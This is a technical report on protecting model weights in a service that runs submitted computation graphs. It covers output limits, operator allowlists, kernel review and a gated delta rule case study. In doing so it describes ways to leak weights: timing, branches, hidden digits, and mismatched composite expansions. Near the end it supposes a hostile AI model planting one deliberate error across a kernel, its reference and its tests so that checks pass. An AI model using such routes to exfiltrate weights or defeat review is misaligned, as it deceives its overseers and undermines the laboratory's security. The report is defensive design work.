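- The weights must be much larger than the outputs, as the SL5 Standard assumes. Thiergart and colleagues call for other controls where they aren't.
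- The limiter must count every route out, including error messages, logs and the timing of replies.
- The shared total for all accounts must keep accumulating over the life of the model.
- A partial copy must be worth much less than a complete one. A small adapter that fine-tuning produced, or a single valuable layer, might fit under the limit.

Small outputs can be valuable even when they contain no weights. Rinberg and colleagues had a small model, Claude Haiku, generate ten yes-or-no questions about each problem, which a larger model, Claude Opus, answered. Among problems that Haiku had failed and a stronger model had solved, Haiku then solved 23 to 72 percent on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. These figures overstate how much knowledge the ten bits carried, because Opus had access to the correct answers, and Haiku did nearly as well on most benchmarks when it answered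 its own questions. Still, an output limit protects the weights much better than it protects the model's knowledge.

The limit severely restricts some research. One set of 8,192 activations at 16 bits takes up 16 KB, which uses 52 seconds of the allowance at 317 bytes per second. A million such sets would exceed the yearly allowance of 10 GB. Researchers would have to analyse such data inside the enclave and export only the results, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest. For example, a graph could train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether activations encode some property, and return its accuracy and 16 KB of coefficients. This is a good reason to keep the graph format fairly expressive, since a graph that can do more of the analysis needs to return less data.

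### Loops, branches and resource use

Without loops, a graph runs each operation at most once, and the validator can work out the number of steps from the file. It can't always do this if the graph contains an unrestricted while loop. With unlimited memory, such a loop can simulate any program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. Fixed tensor sizes make the question answerable in theory, but even 1,000 bits of changing data have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, far too many to check.

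Removing loops also makes labels easier to track. Küchler and colleagues say their proofs are possible because machine-learning graphs have limited control flow, whereas similar analysis of ordinary programs can usually only detect possible leaks. Branches can still leak information about the weights. For example, a graph might return 1 if a certain weight is positive and 0 otherwise. The result reveals the weight's sign even though neither constant came from the weights, so the validator must add the condition's label to every result of the branch.

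Branches and loops can also leak information about the weights through running time. A loop could repeat as many times as the value of a 16-bit weight, and a researcher who measured the delay precisely enough would learn all 16 bits without receiving any output. The service could prevent most of this leakage by holding each result until the job's time allowance expired, but every job would then take as long as its worst case. Graphs with fixed shapes and no loops or branches have much steadier running times.

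None of this prevents the main leak, because a graph can return W without a loop or a branch. The restrictions mainly make resource use predictable, and they cost something in each kind of workload:

- Text generation repeats the model once for each token. Writing out 500 repetitions for an 80-layer model takes about 520,000 operations for attention alone, or roughly 100 MB at 200 bytes each. The trusted service could instead run a one-token graph repeatedly and stop at the end marker.
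- Some numerical methods repeat until the error is small enough. A researcher could use a fixed number of steps and ignore the surplus ones. If 100 steps are usually enough but the graph always runs 500, the job takes five times as long.
- A graph can replace a branch by computing both sides and selecting one result. This is cheap for a mask but expensive when each side is a large network.

A reasonable compromise is to allow loops with a fixed maximum number of iterations and refuse all others. Most of these workloads would then run nearly as well as before, although their running times would still vary.

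A graph without loops can still use huge amounts of memory or computation. If it starts with a tensor holding one 32-bit number and doubles it 40 times by concatenating it with itself, the result has 2⁴⁰ elements and occupies 4.4 TB, yet the file is only a few kilobytes. Similarly, if each of 30 functions calls the previous one twice, expanding them produces more than a billion operations. The validator should calculate the expanded size before it expands anything.

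### Which limits depend on the format

All three formats can express the identity graph, the 16-run extraction, hidden digits and compression, because these need at most basic arithmetic. Strict non-interference would forbid inference in all three, and the output limit applies to bytes regardless of format. Changing the boundary format therefore wouldn't reduce how much a permitted graph can leak.

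The formats do differ in how much work it takes to bound loops and track labels:

| | StableHLO | ExportedProgram | ONNX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops the validator can bound | while, with a checked or added counter | while_loop, with a checked or added counter | Scan, or Loop with a constant maximum |
| Branches | if, case | cond | If |
| Operators without a reliable label rule | custom_call | as_strided, uninitialized tensors, custom operators | operators from other domains |
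| Starting point for label rules | the written specification | the operator schemas and PyTorch's code | Küchler and colleagues' open-source checker |

ONNX has a modest advantage for loops, because Scan can be checked without analysing a counter. It also has an advantage for labels because a checker already exists, though it doesn't cover every operator and would need a new label for the weights. For StableHLO, a laboratory would have to write about 100 rules, and the rules for operators such as reduce would also have to examine the function inside the operator. ExportedProgram needs the most care, because labels can't reliably track as_strided and similar operators, but the strict allowlist already excludes them.

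## Maintaining an operator allowlist as model architectures change

New model architectures sometimes need operations that an existing allowlist lacks. If reviewers take months over each request, researchers will look for ways around the service, but if reviewers approve everything quickly, the list soon stops restricting much. Browser developers have dealt with a similar problem for years, because browsers let untrusted websites submit computation graphs.

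### WebNN and graphs from untrusted websites

WebNN is a browser interface that lets a website build a graph from a fixed set of operators and run it on the visitor's processor, GPU or AI chip. *Intent to Prototype* (Hu, 2021) proposed adding it to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and Chrome's security and privacy reviewers asked questions about it in January 2022. Four years later, WebNN was still not on by default. Chromium's developers had planned a public trial for versions 145 to 147, but in January 2026 they postponed it by at least one version because of release-blocking issues. W3C, the web's main standards body, published an updated Candidate Recommendation that month (Kostiainen, 2026).

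Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2025) identifies WebNN's main security risk as exposing the operating system's machine-learning frameworks to malicious content. Chromium defends against this by sandboxing the process that communicates with the GPU and by fuzz testing. The proposal compares the risk to that of WebGPU, which lets websites write their own GPU programs, but notes that WebNN's operators are less expressive.

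Several design decisions in W3C's *Web Neural Network API* (2024) would also suit a weight service. Building a graph only constructs data, and nothing runs until the website supplies inputs, so browser developers can concentrate their hardening on one method. Websites can't add their own GPU code. W3C also defines high-level functions in terms of smaller operators, so a browser can replace a faulty native version with the smaller operators without breaking any website.

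WPT's *Web Neural Network API Test Suite* describes two kinds of test for each operator. Validation tests submit invalid calls and confirm that the browser rejects them. For matrix multiplication, the browser must raise an error if either input has fewer than two dimensions or if the shapes are incompatible. Conformance tests submit valid calls and check the numerical results, and the suite can repeat them on different kinds of chip. A laboratory could create similar validation tests by storing, for each entry on its allowlist, some graphs that the validator must reject.

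Anyone who proposes a new WebNN operator has to answer four questions, which *Contributing to the Web Neural Network API* sets out:

- What will users gain, and why aren't the existing operators sufficient?
- Which specific models need it?
- Which popular frameworks already have it or something similar?
- On which platforms can browser developers implement it?

At least two reviewers must then examine the change. The largest recent addition was 12 operators for transformers. The working group added them after analysing the 20 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, which covered tasks such as text generation, speech recognition and image segmentation (Kostiainen, 2025). The group has also removed high-level operators where smaller ones perform well enough. According to *WebNN Implementation Status & Testing Strategy*, the specification now has about 95 operations, close to StableHLO's total.

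The working group also added a function that lets a website check which operators and types a browser supports before building a graph. A weight service should publish its allowlist in the same way. Researchers would waste fewer submissions, and an attacker could discover the list by trial and error even if it were kept secret.

However, WebNN is a useful precedent only for keeping a hostile graph from taking over a machine, not for preventing composition attacks. It protects the visitor's computer from the website, and the website supplies the weights as well as the graph, so no weights need protecting from the graph's author. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* explicitly states that Chrome does not try to hide weights from its users.

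The same guidelines come closest to officially endorsing an operator allowlist. They recommend that a trusted process manage model hosting, so that an untrustworthy model can reach only "the right set of operations". They also recommend limiting output size, fuzzing the exposed interfaces, and disabling custom operators that might parse complex formats such as images or video.

### Operators added since 2023

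ONNX's history shows how often new architectures lead to new operators. The table combines ONNX's list of operator versions with its release notes, including *Releases* and ONNX (2025).

| Operator set | New operators in the default domain | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | DeformConv | image models |
| 20 | AffineGrid, Gelu, ImageDecoder, RegexFullMatch, StringConcat, StringSplit | image models, transformers, preparing inputs |
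| 21 and 22 | none | – |
| 23 | Attention, RMSNormalization, RotaryEmbedding | transformer language models |
| 24 | Swish, TensorScatter | transformers, including stored attention data during text generation |
| 25 | none | – |
| 26 | BitCast, CumProd | general arithmetic |
| 27 | LinearAttention, CausalConvWithState | linear-attention and Mamba models |

That makes 16 new operators in about three years, of which eight mainly serve language models. A small review team can manage five or six new operators a year. Revisions take more work. Set 22 added no operators but changed nearly 50 existing ones, and a laboratory that moves its pinned version past that set has to review every changed operator on its list.

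The table also includes operators that a weight service should never admit. ImageDecoder parses image files inside the graph, the kind of operation Chromium recommends disabling or isolating, and RegexFullMatch runs a text-pattern matcher. Researchers lose almost nothing without these operators, because they can decode images and prepare text before they submit a job.

StableHLO has grown more slowly, from 96 operations in OpenXLA's older count to 98 shortly before version 1.0. Its operations are lower-level, so attention and its successors are all combinations of multiplications, sums and exponentials. A new architecture therefore usually changes the graph but not the StableHLO allowlist, although a graph of small operations may run slowly.

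### Four ways to support a new layer

The easiest solution is to decompose the layer into operators that the service already permits. The allowlist and the trusted code stay the same, and the researcher can start the same day. ONNX has a similar principle for additions, under which an operator that can be expressed with other ONNX operators should become a function, with its expansion in the specification.

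Decomposition still needs testing. ONNX Runtime handles one new 16-bit form of Range by expanding ONNX's definition into simpler operators, which saves writing a kernel. But according to the project, its Python test series doesn't run the reference test for the other new form, bfloat16.

The next option is a composite, which keeps the layer's name and settings in the file along with its expansion into small operations. The compiler can recognize the layer and choose a better way to combine those operations, using code that the laboratory already trusts. Reviewers have to check the expansion and decide how the service should treat the name.

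A hand-written kernel carries more risk because the laboratory adds machine code that runs beside the weights. But if the kernel implements a composite operation, the service can later remove it and run the operations that make up the composite instead.

Adding a new primitive takes the most work because it can't be expanded into operators already on the list. In ONNX's operator set 26, CumProd is an avoidable primitive, since a bounded loop can also multiply numbers cumulatively along an axis. BitCast is a necessary one. *ONNX v1.21.0 Released* (Fehlner, 2026) describes it as reinterpreting data without copying it, and ordinary arithmetic has no convenient equivalent. BitCast would also let a graph pack the exact bits of a weight into another number. Refusing it would only make hiding weights clumsier, because an attacker can already do so with rounding and addition, but a reviewer should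 still ask which experiment needs it.

### Composites in StableHLO and Core AI

Gleason (2023), in *[RFC] StableHLO Extensibility*, offered two designs for extending StableHLO, and the discussion had led to the composite operation by March 2024. A composite for a hypothetical layer looks like this, in the form that OpenXLA documents:

```
stablehlo.composite "lab.my_layer" %x, %state {
  decomposition = @my_layer_impl,
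  version = 1,
  composite_attributes = { "scale": 0.088 }
}
```

my_layer_impl is an ordinary function elsewhere in the file that, according to the JAX documentation, defines what the composite means. If a compiler recognizes the composite's name, version, settings and types, it may produce faster code. Otherwise, it compiles the function.

IREE, an open-source compiler, used to reject any JAX model that contained a composite, even one for the inverse cosine. *[StableHLO] Legalize composite ops to calls in the input pipeline* fixed this by making IREE replace each composite with a call to its expansion immediately after reading the file. StableHLO's library includes the pass that does this, with an option to leave a chosen list of composites intact.

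Those defaults suit a weight service well, because it can expand every composite except those for which it has a reviewed kernel. But the attacker writes both the composite's name and its expansion. If a file named an approved kernel but supplied an expansion with a smaller result, a validator that checked only the expansion would reserve too little memory, and the kernel might write past the end of it. The service should compare the name, version, settings and types with its own record, discard the submitted expansion, and insert the one its reviewers approved.

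Apple's converter for Core AI, its software for running models on its devices, reads an ExportedProgram and keeps certain layers whole as composites. According to Apple's *Composite ops API reference*, the developer marks some of these layers explicitly, such as RMSNorm and attention, and the converter recognizes others from their ATen operators. For an explicitly marked layer, the developer supplies the module's class, a composite name and the settings that define it. The function for declaring new composites, *generate_composite_decl*, also requires a version number.

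Apple's *Composite Ops Guide* uses RMSNorm, which rescales a layer's values, as an example. The example runs the original and converted models on the same random 2 × 16 × 64 input and accepts differences of about 0.0001. This catches ordinary conversion mistakes. But a hostile input may have a different shape or extreme values, so a service protecting weights needs far more tests before it trusts a kernel.

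### The gated delta rule

A useful test case is the gated delta rule, which Qwen3.5 and other recent language models use in place of some attention layers. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. The gated delta rule instead keeps a matrix S of fixed size and updates it after each token. For token t, with query q, key k and value v, ONNX's *LinearAttention* defines the update and the output o as:

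Sₜ = exp(gₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜ ⊗ (vₜ − exp(gₜ) Sₜ₋₁ᵀ kₜ)

oₜ = c qₜᵀ Sₜ

The symbol ⊗ means the outer product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. The model computes g and β from the token, and c is a fixed scale. The negative number g makes old memories fade. The term in brackets is the difference between the new value and what the faded memory returns for this key, and β controls how much of that difference the layer stores.

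For example, suppose S is (4, 2) and the decay factor exp(g) is 0.5, so the memory decays to (2, 1). The key (1, 0) then retrieves 2. If the new value is 6, the error is 4, and with β = 0.5 the layer adds 2 to the first number, making the memory (4, 1). A query of (1, 1), with c = 1, then returns 5.

One step takes 12 lines in StableHLO, with types and most settings left out:

```
%a  = exponential(%g)
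%ab = broadcast_in_dim(%a)
%D  = multiply(%S, %ab)         // fade the memory
%p  = dot_general(%k, %D)       // look up the key
%e  = subtract(%v, %p)          // error
%bb = broadcast_in_dim(%beta)
%u  = multiply(%e, %bb)
%w  = dot_general(%k, %u)       // outer product
%S2 = add(%D, %w)               // new memory
%r  = dot_general(%q, %S2)
%c  = constant(0.088)           // 1 / sqrt(128)
%o  = multiply(%r, %c)
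```

Ordinary attention already uses all seven of these operators. To process a whole prompt, the graph runs the step inside a while loop with a fixed limit, selects each token with dynamic_slice and stores each result with dynamic_update_slice. ONNX can express the same loop with Scan, and ExportedProgram with while_loop, so none of the three formats needs a new primitive for this architecture.

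### How much speed a fused kernel would save

The loop is slow because a GPU has to start many small operations one after another. For one layer with 32 heads, a 128 × 128 memory per head and a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the arithmetic is roughly 30 billion operations, which would take about one millisecond on a chip that performs 30 trillion per second. If each of the 11 computing steps per token takes 5 microseconds to start, the loop needs about 0.45 seconds. A compiler that merges the steps into four launches per token would reduce this to about 0.16 seconds. A model with 36 such layers would therefore spend about 6 to 16 seconds on one prompt.

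Text generation slows down less because the loop runs only once per layer for each new token. The extra launches add about 0.5 to 1.8 milliseconds per token across 36 layers. Most researchers could tolerate this for a large model that already takes 10 or 20 milliseconds per token.

A better decomposition removes most of the delay for long prompts. ONNX's definition allows an implementation to process tokens in blocks, with a suggested size of 64. Let S₀ be the memory at the start of a block, and let Aᵢ = exp(g₁ + … + gᵢ) be the total decay up to token i. If uᵢ is the correction that token i writes to the memory, the recurrence gives:

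uᵢ = βᵢ (vᵢ − Aᵢ S₀ᵀ kᵢ − Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹤ᵢ₎ (Aᵢ / Aⱼ)(kⱼ · kᵢ) uⱼ)

Each correction depends only on earlier ones, so the 64 equations form a triangular system, (I + L) U = R. The rows of U are the corrections, L contains the coefficients of the earlier ones, and R contains everything that doesn't involve them. Because L has zeros on and above its diagonal, its 64th power is zero, and the inverse has an exact form that needs only matrix multiplication and addition:

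(I + L)⁻¹ = (I − L)(I + L²)(I + L⁴)(I + L⁸)(I + L¹⁶)(I + L³²)

The matrix L doesn't depend on S₀, so the graph can compute this inverse for all 128 blocks at once. Only about eight steps per block still have to run in sequence, and they take around 5 milliseconds in total.

| Method | New code to trust | Rough time for one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Graph that handles one token at a time | none | 160 to 450 ms |
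| Graph that handles 64 tokens at a time | none | 5 to 10 ms |
| Fused kernel | the kernel and its shape rule | one to a few ms |

These estimates suggest that a reviewer who receives a request for a fast kernel should first ask for a better graph. A laboratory would need to check them against measurements on its own chips. It would also need to check the accuracy of the block method, since repeated powers of L can magnify rounding errors.

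Many models that use the gated delta rule also need a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. ONNX's *CausalConvWithState* notes that this operator replaces a sequence of Concat, Conv and Slice. With a window of four tokens, a graph can also compute the convolution with four multiplications and three additions, without any convolution operator. A request to add this kernel to the allowlist should normally be refused unless measurements show a serious delay without it.

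### What a reviewer must check in the kernel

If the block method is still too slow, the laboratory might consider a fused kernel for the gated delta rule, but the kernel's name does not establish what it computes. In the formula in Apple's *GatedDeltaUpdate* documentation, the old memory fades in the first term but not in the error term. With that formula, the key in the small example would retrieve 4, the error would be 2, and the final output would be 4 instead of the 5 that ONNX's definition gives. The omission may be a documentation error. FlashInfer-Bench publishes a short sequence of operations that fades the memory first, as ONNX's definition does.

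Apple's operator also rescales queries and keys to unit length by default, whereas ONNX's never does. A graph moved between the two without adjusting for this difference would give wrong results even if both kernels were correct.

Output sizes need equal care. In April 2026, ONNX Runtime added fused kernels for CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs (*Add LinearAttention and CausalConvState ops for Qwen3.5*). Months later, *Fix LinearAttention output shape inference for standard GQA (q > kv)* corrected a mismatch between the kernel's output size and the predicted size. When a model had more query heads than key and value heads, the kernel produced one output per query head, but the prediction counted only the key and value heads. In the reported example, the predicted size was 128 numbers per token and the actual size was 256.

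The kernel reserved the right amount of memory itself, so the error only stopped some models from loading. In a service that reserved memory based on the validator's prediction, the same mismatch could let the kernel overwrite other data. The bug went unnoticed because the predicted and actual sizes match whenever query heads don't outnumber key and value heads.

A reviewer should also check these points:

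- The optional outputs. In operator set 29, ONNX's LinearAttention can return the memory after every token. For the layer in the speed estimate, that comes to 17 GB, so the allowlist should refuse this output.
- The final memory. It takes up 2.1 MB per layer and depends on the weights. At RAND's limit of 1 percent of a one-terabyte model per year, returning it once would use nearly two hours of the allowance. If a later job needs it, the service should keep it in protected storage and give the researcher only a reference.
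- The settings that supposedly don't matter. ONNX describes the block size as a hint that doesn't change the result, but a kernel may use it to decide how much on-chip memory to reserve. The allowlist should fix it at 64.
- The precision. Set 29 requires 32-bit arithmetic inside the recurrence, while set 27 only recommends a suitable type for the memory. Two correct kernels for set 27 can therefore drift apart on long prompts.
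- The awkward lengths, such as 0, 1, 63, 64 and 65 tokens. ONNX Runtime's developers added tests with more than one block only when they fixed the size prediction.
- The memory left over from earlier jobs. ONNX forbids the operator from keeping anything between calls, and a test should confirm that the kernel doesn't.

ONNX introduced the operator in operator set 27 and had already rewritten it for set 29, which adds a separate number of value heads. A laboratory that approved the first version quickly would soon have to review the second.

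### From request to removal

A laboratory needs a fixed procedure for adding kernels and primitives. Decompositions can skip it because they add nothing to the trusted code. The public projects' rules are a good starting point, but a laboratory can't just adopt their decisions. ONNX's rules exclude operators used only in a private model, which developers are expected to implement as custom operators. WebNN's rules call for an operator to be supported in several popular frameworks. A laboratory's newest architectures are usually private, so it will often need an operator before any public project would consider it.

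1. Request. The researcher identifies the experiment and model, the exact sizes and types it uses, and how often the job will run. The request includes a version of the layer built from permitted operators.
2. Proof that decomposition fails. Someone other than the requester tries to improve that version and times it on the service's hardware with random weights. The relevant figure is the delay to the complete job, since a layer that runs five times slower may add only a few percent. A laboratory might require the job to take at least twice as long before it considers a kernel.
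3. Specification. Reviewers write down the formula, every permitted setting, the shape rule, the memory limit, and the way labels pass from inputs to outputs. They also define what happens at the boundaries, such as an empty input.
4. Reference implementation. A second person writes slow, simple code from the specification without looking at the kernel. ONNX requires a Python implementation that covers all the expected behaviour and waives this only in extremely rare cases.
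5. Fuzzing. The laboratory adds the operator to the fuzzer for its own service and compares the results with the reference. It also tests graphs that the validator has to refuse, as WebNN's developers do.
6. Sign-off. ONNX requires approval from at least two members of its operators group. For a weight service, neither reviewer should belong to the team that made the request, and one of them should try to leak weights with the new operator and those already on the list.
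7. Version pin. The laboratory builds the kernel from reviewed source code, signs the result and records its hash. A change to the source, the compiler or the permitted sizes requires a new entry.
8. Usage log. The service counts how often jobs use each operator and with which settings. The log stays inside the enclave, because an attacker could use the counts to send data out.
9. Removal. Each entry has an expiry date, and the laboratory removes it if nobody uses it or if a reviewer finds a flaw.

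The finished entry for the gated delta rule might look like this:

```
composite       lab.gated_delta, version 1
inputs          bfloat16, memory in float32
heads           16 query, 16 key, 32 value
head width      128
tokens          1 to 8192
block size      64 only
outputs         result, final memory (protected storage)
expansion       hash of the approved 64-token graph
kernel          hash of the signed binary
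expires         six months after approval
```

Anything outside these limits is refused, even if the kernel could handle it. Narrow limits reduce the number of cases to test. They would also have protected a laboratory from ONNX Runtime's size error, because an entry for 16 query heads and 32 value heads wouldn't have permitted the models that triggered it.

An entry is easy to remove when it has an expansion. The service deletes the kernel, and jobs that used it run more slowly until the laboratory installs a corrected version. For StableHLO, the service could do this by taking one name off the list of composites it leaves intact.

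Primitives are harder to remove because some experiments would stop working. ONNX doesn't deprecate an operator until a replacement exists, and it advises against removing functions at all because some runtimes may have fast kernels for them. That policy makes sense for a public standard with unknown users, but a laboratory can ask its users what they need, so it has no reason to keep rarely used code beside the weights.

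A periodic review should find operators such as the four WebNN has for recurrent networks, an older design that transformers have largely replaced. Each takes 10 to 15 parameters, and one implementer estimated that supporting all four would take 2,000 to 3,000 lines of code. The implementer postponed the work, partly because the working group was discussing whether to replace these operators with smaller ones.

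### Pressure to approve quickly

Difficult requests to add an operator will probably come with a deadline. A new architecture will work well, an important experiment will depend on it, and only the review team's approval will be missing. If the team can only approve or refuse, it will find it hard to keep refusing.

Decomposition gives the team a third option. The researcher can run the slow version immediately, and the review affects only when the job gets faster. The laboratory can also spend more on hardware for a few weeks, which is usually better than rushing a change to the trusted code. Chromium's postponed trial shows that a large project can also wait when it finds a serious problem, although nobody's research depended on WebNN in the meantime.

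If the laboratory must make an exception, it could run the unreviewed kernel in a separate enclave that holds only the model the experiment needs, with a much lower output limit and an expiry date a few days away. A hostile kernel could still read all of that model's weights, so the limit on outgoing data would be the main protection. This arrangement wouldn't be acceptable for the laboratory's most valuable model.

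If AI agents run thousands of experiments, they may request more operators in a week than human researchers do in a year. Most of these requests should end with the operator decomposed into ones already on the allowlist, and the agents can do that work themselves. A fixed monthly limit on new kernels would avoid overloading reviewers by making requesters compete for review time.

### Kernels written by users and by AI

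An allowlist of mathematical operators cannot accommodate research on GPU kernels themselves. *Core AI PyTorch Extensions (coreai-torch)* describes how Apple lets developers put their own GPU code directly into a model. This is reasonable when the developer owns both the model and the device. In a weight service, a submitted kernel could read any memory that the GPU process can reach, so the validator has to reject it.

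Requiring review of new kernels burdens researchers less than it seems to. They can develop and time a kernel outside the enclave, using random weights of the right shape, because speed rarely depends on the weights' values. A kernel needs review only if they want to use it on the real weights.

AI systems already help write the code that a laboratory would review. ONNX's notes for release 1.22.0 list new instruction files that guide AI agents through adding operators, function expansions and shape rules. They also list a fix by Copilot, an AI coding assistant, for an out-of-bounds read in the shape rules for convolution and pooling. Google's agents write fixes for XLA, subject to human approval. Refusing all AI-written code would therefore rule out much of the software the service depends on.

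If the same AI model writes the experiment, the kernel, the reference implementation and the tests, a hostile model could put the same deliberate mistake in all of them, and every comparison would succeed. The laboratory should have a person or an unrelated model write the reference and the tests. It should also compile the kernel itself, since the requester could supply a binary that doesn't match the source.

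Formal verification would provide stronger evidence than fuzzing because a computer-checked proof covers every permitted input. For a weight service, the most useful property to prove is that the kernel reads and writes only inside the tensors it receives, for every size in the allowlist entry. This is easier to prove for narrow entries because their head counts and block size are constants. Proving that the results are correct is harder because floating-point rounding depends on the order of operations, but the laboratory can test correctness against the reference.

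Such a proof would still depend on the compiler and on an accurate model of the chip. It also wouldn't stop a graph from using the verified kernel to send weights to the output. But nobody would need to trust the kernel's author on memory safety, so it would matter much less whether that author was a colleague, an outside developer or an AI model.
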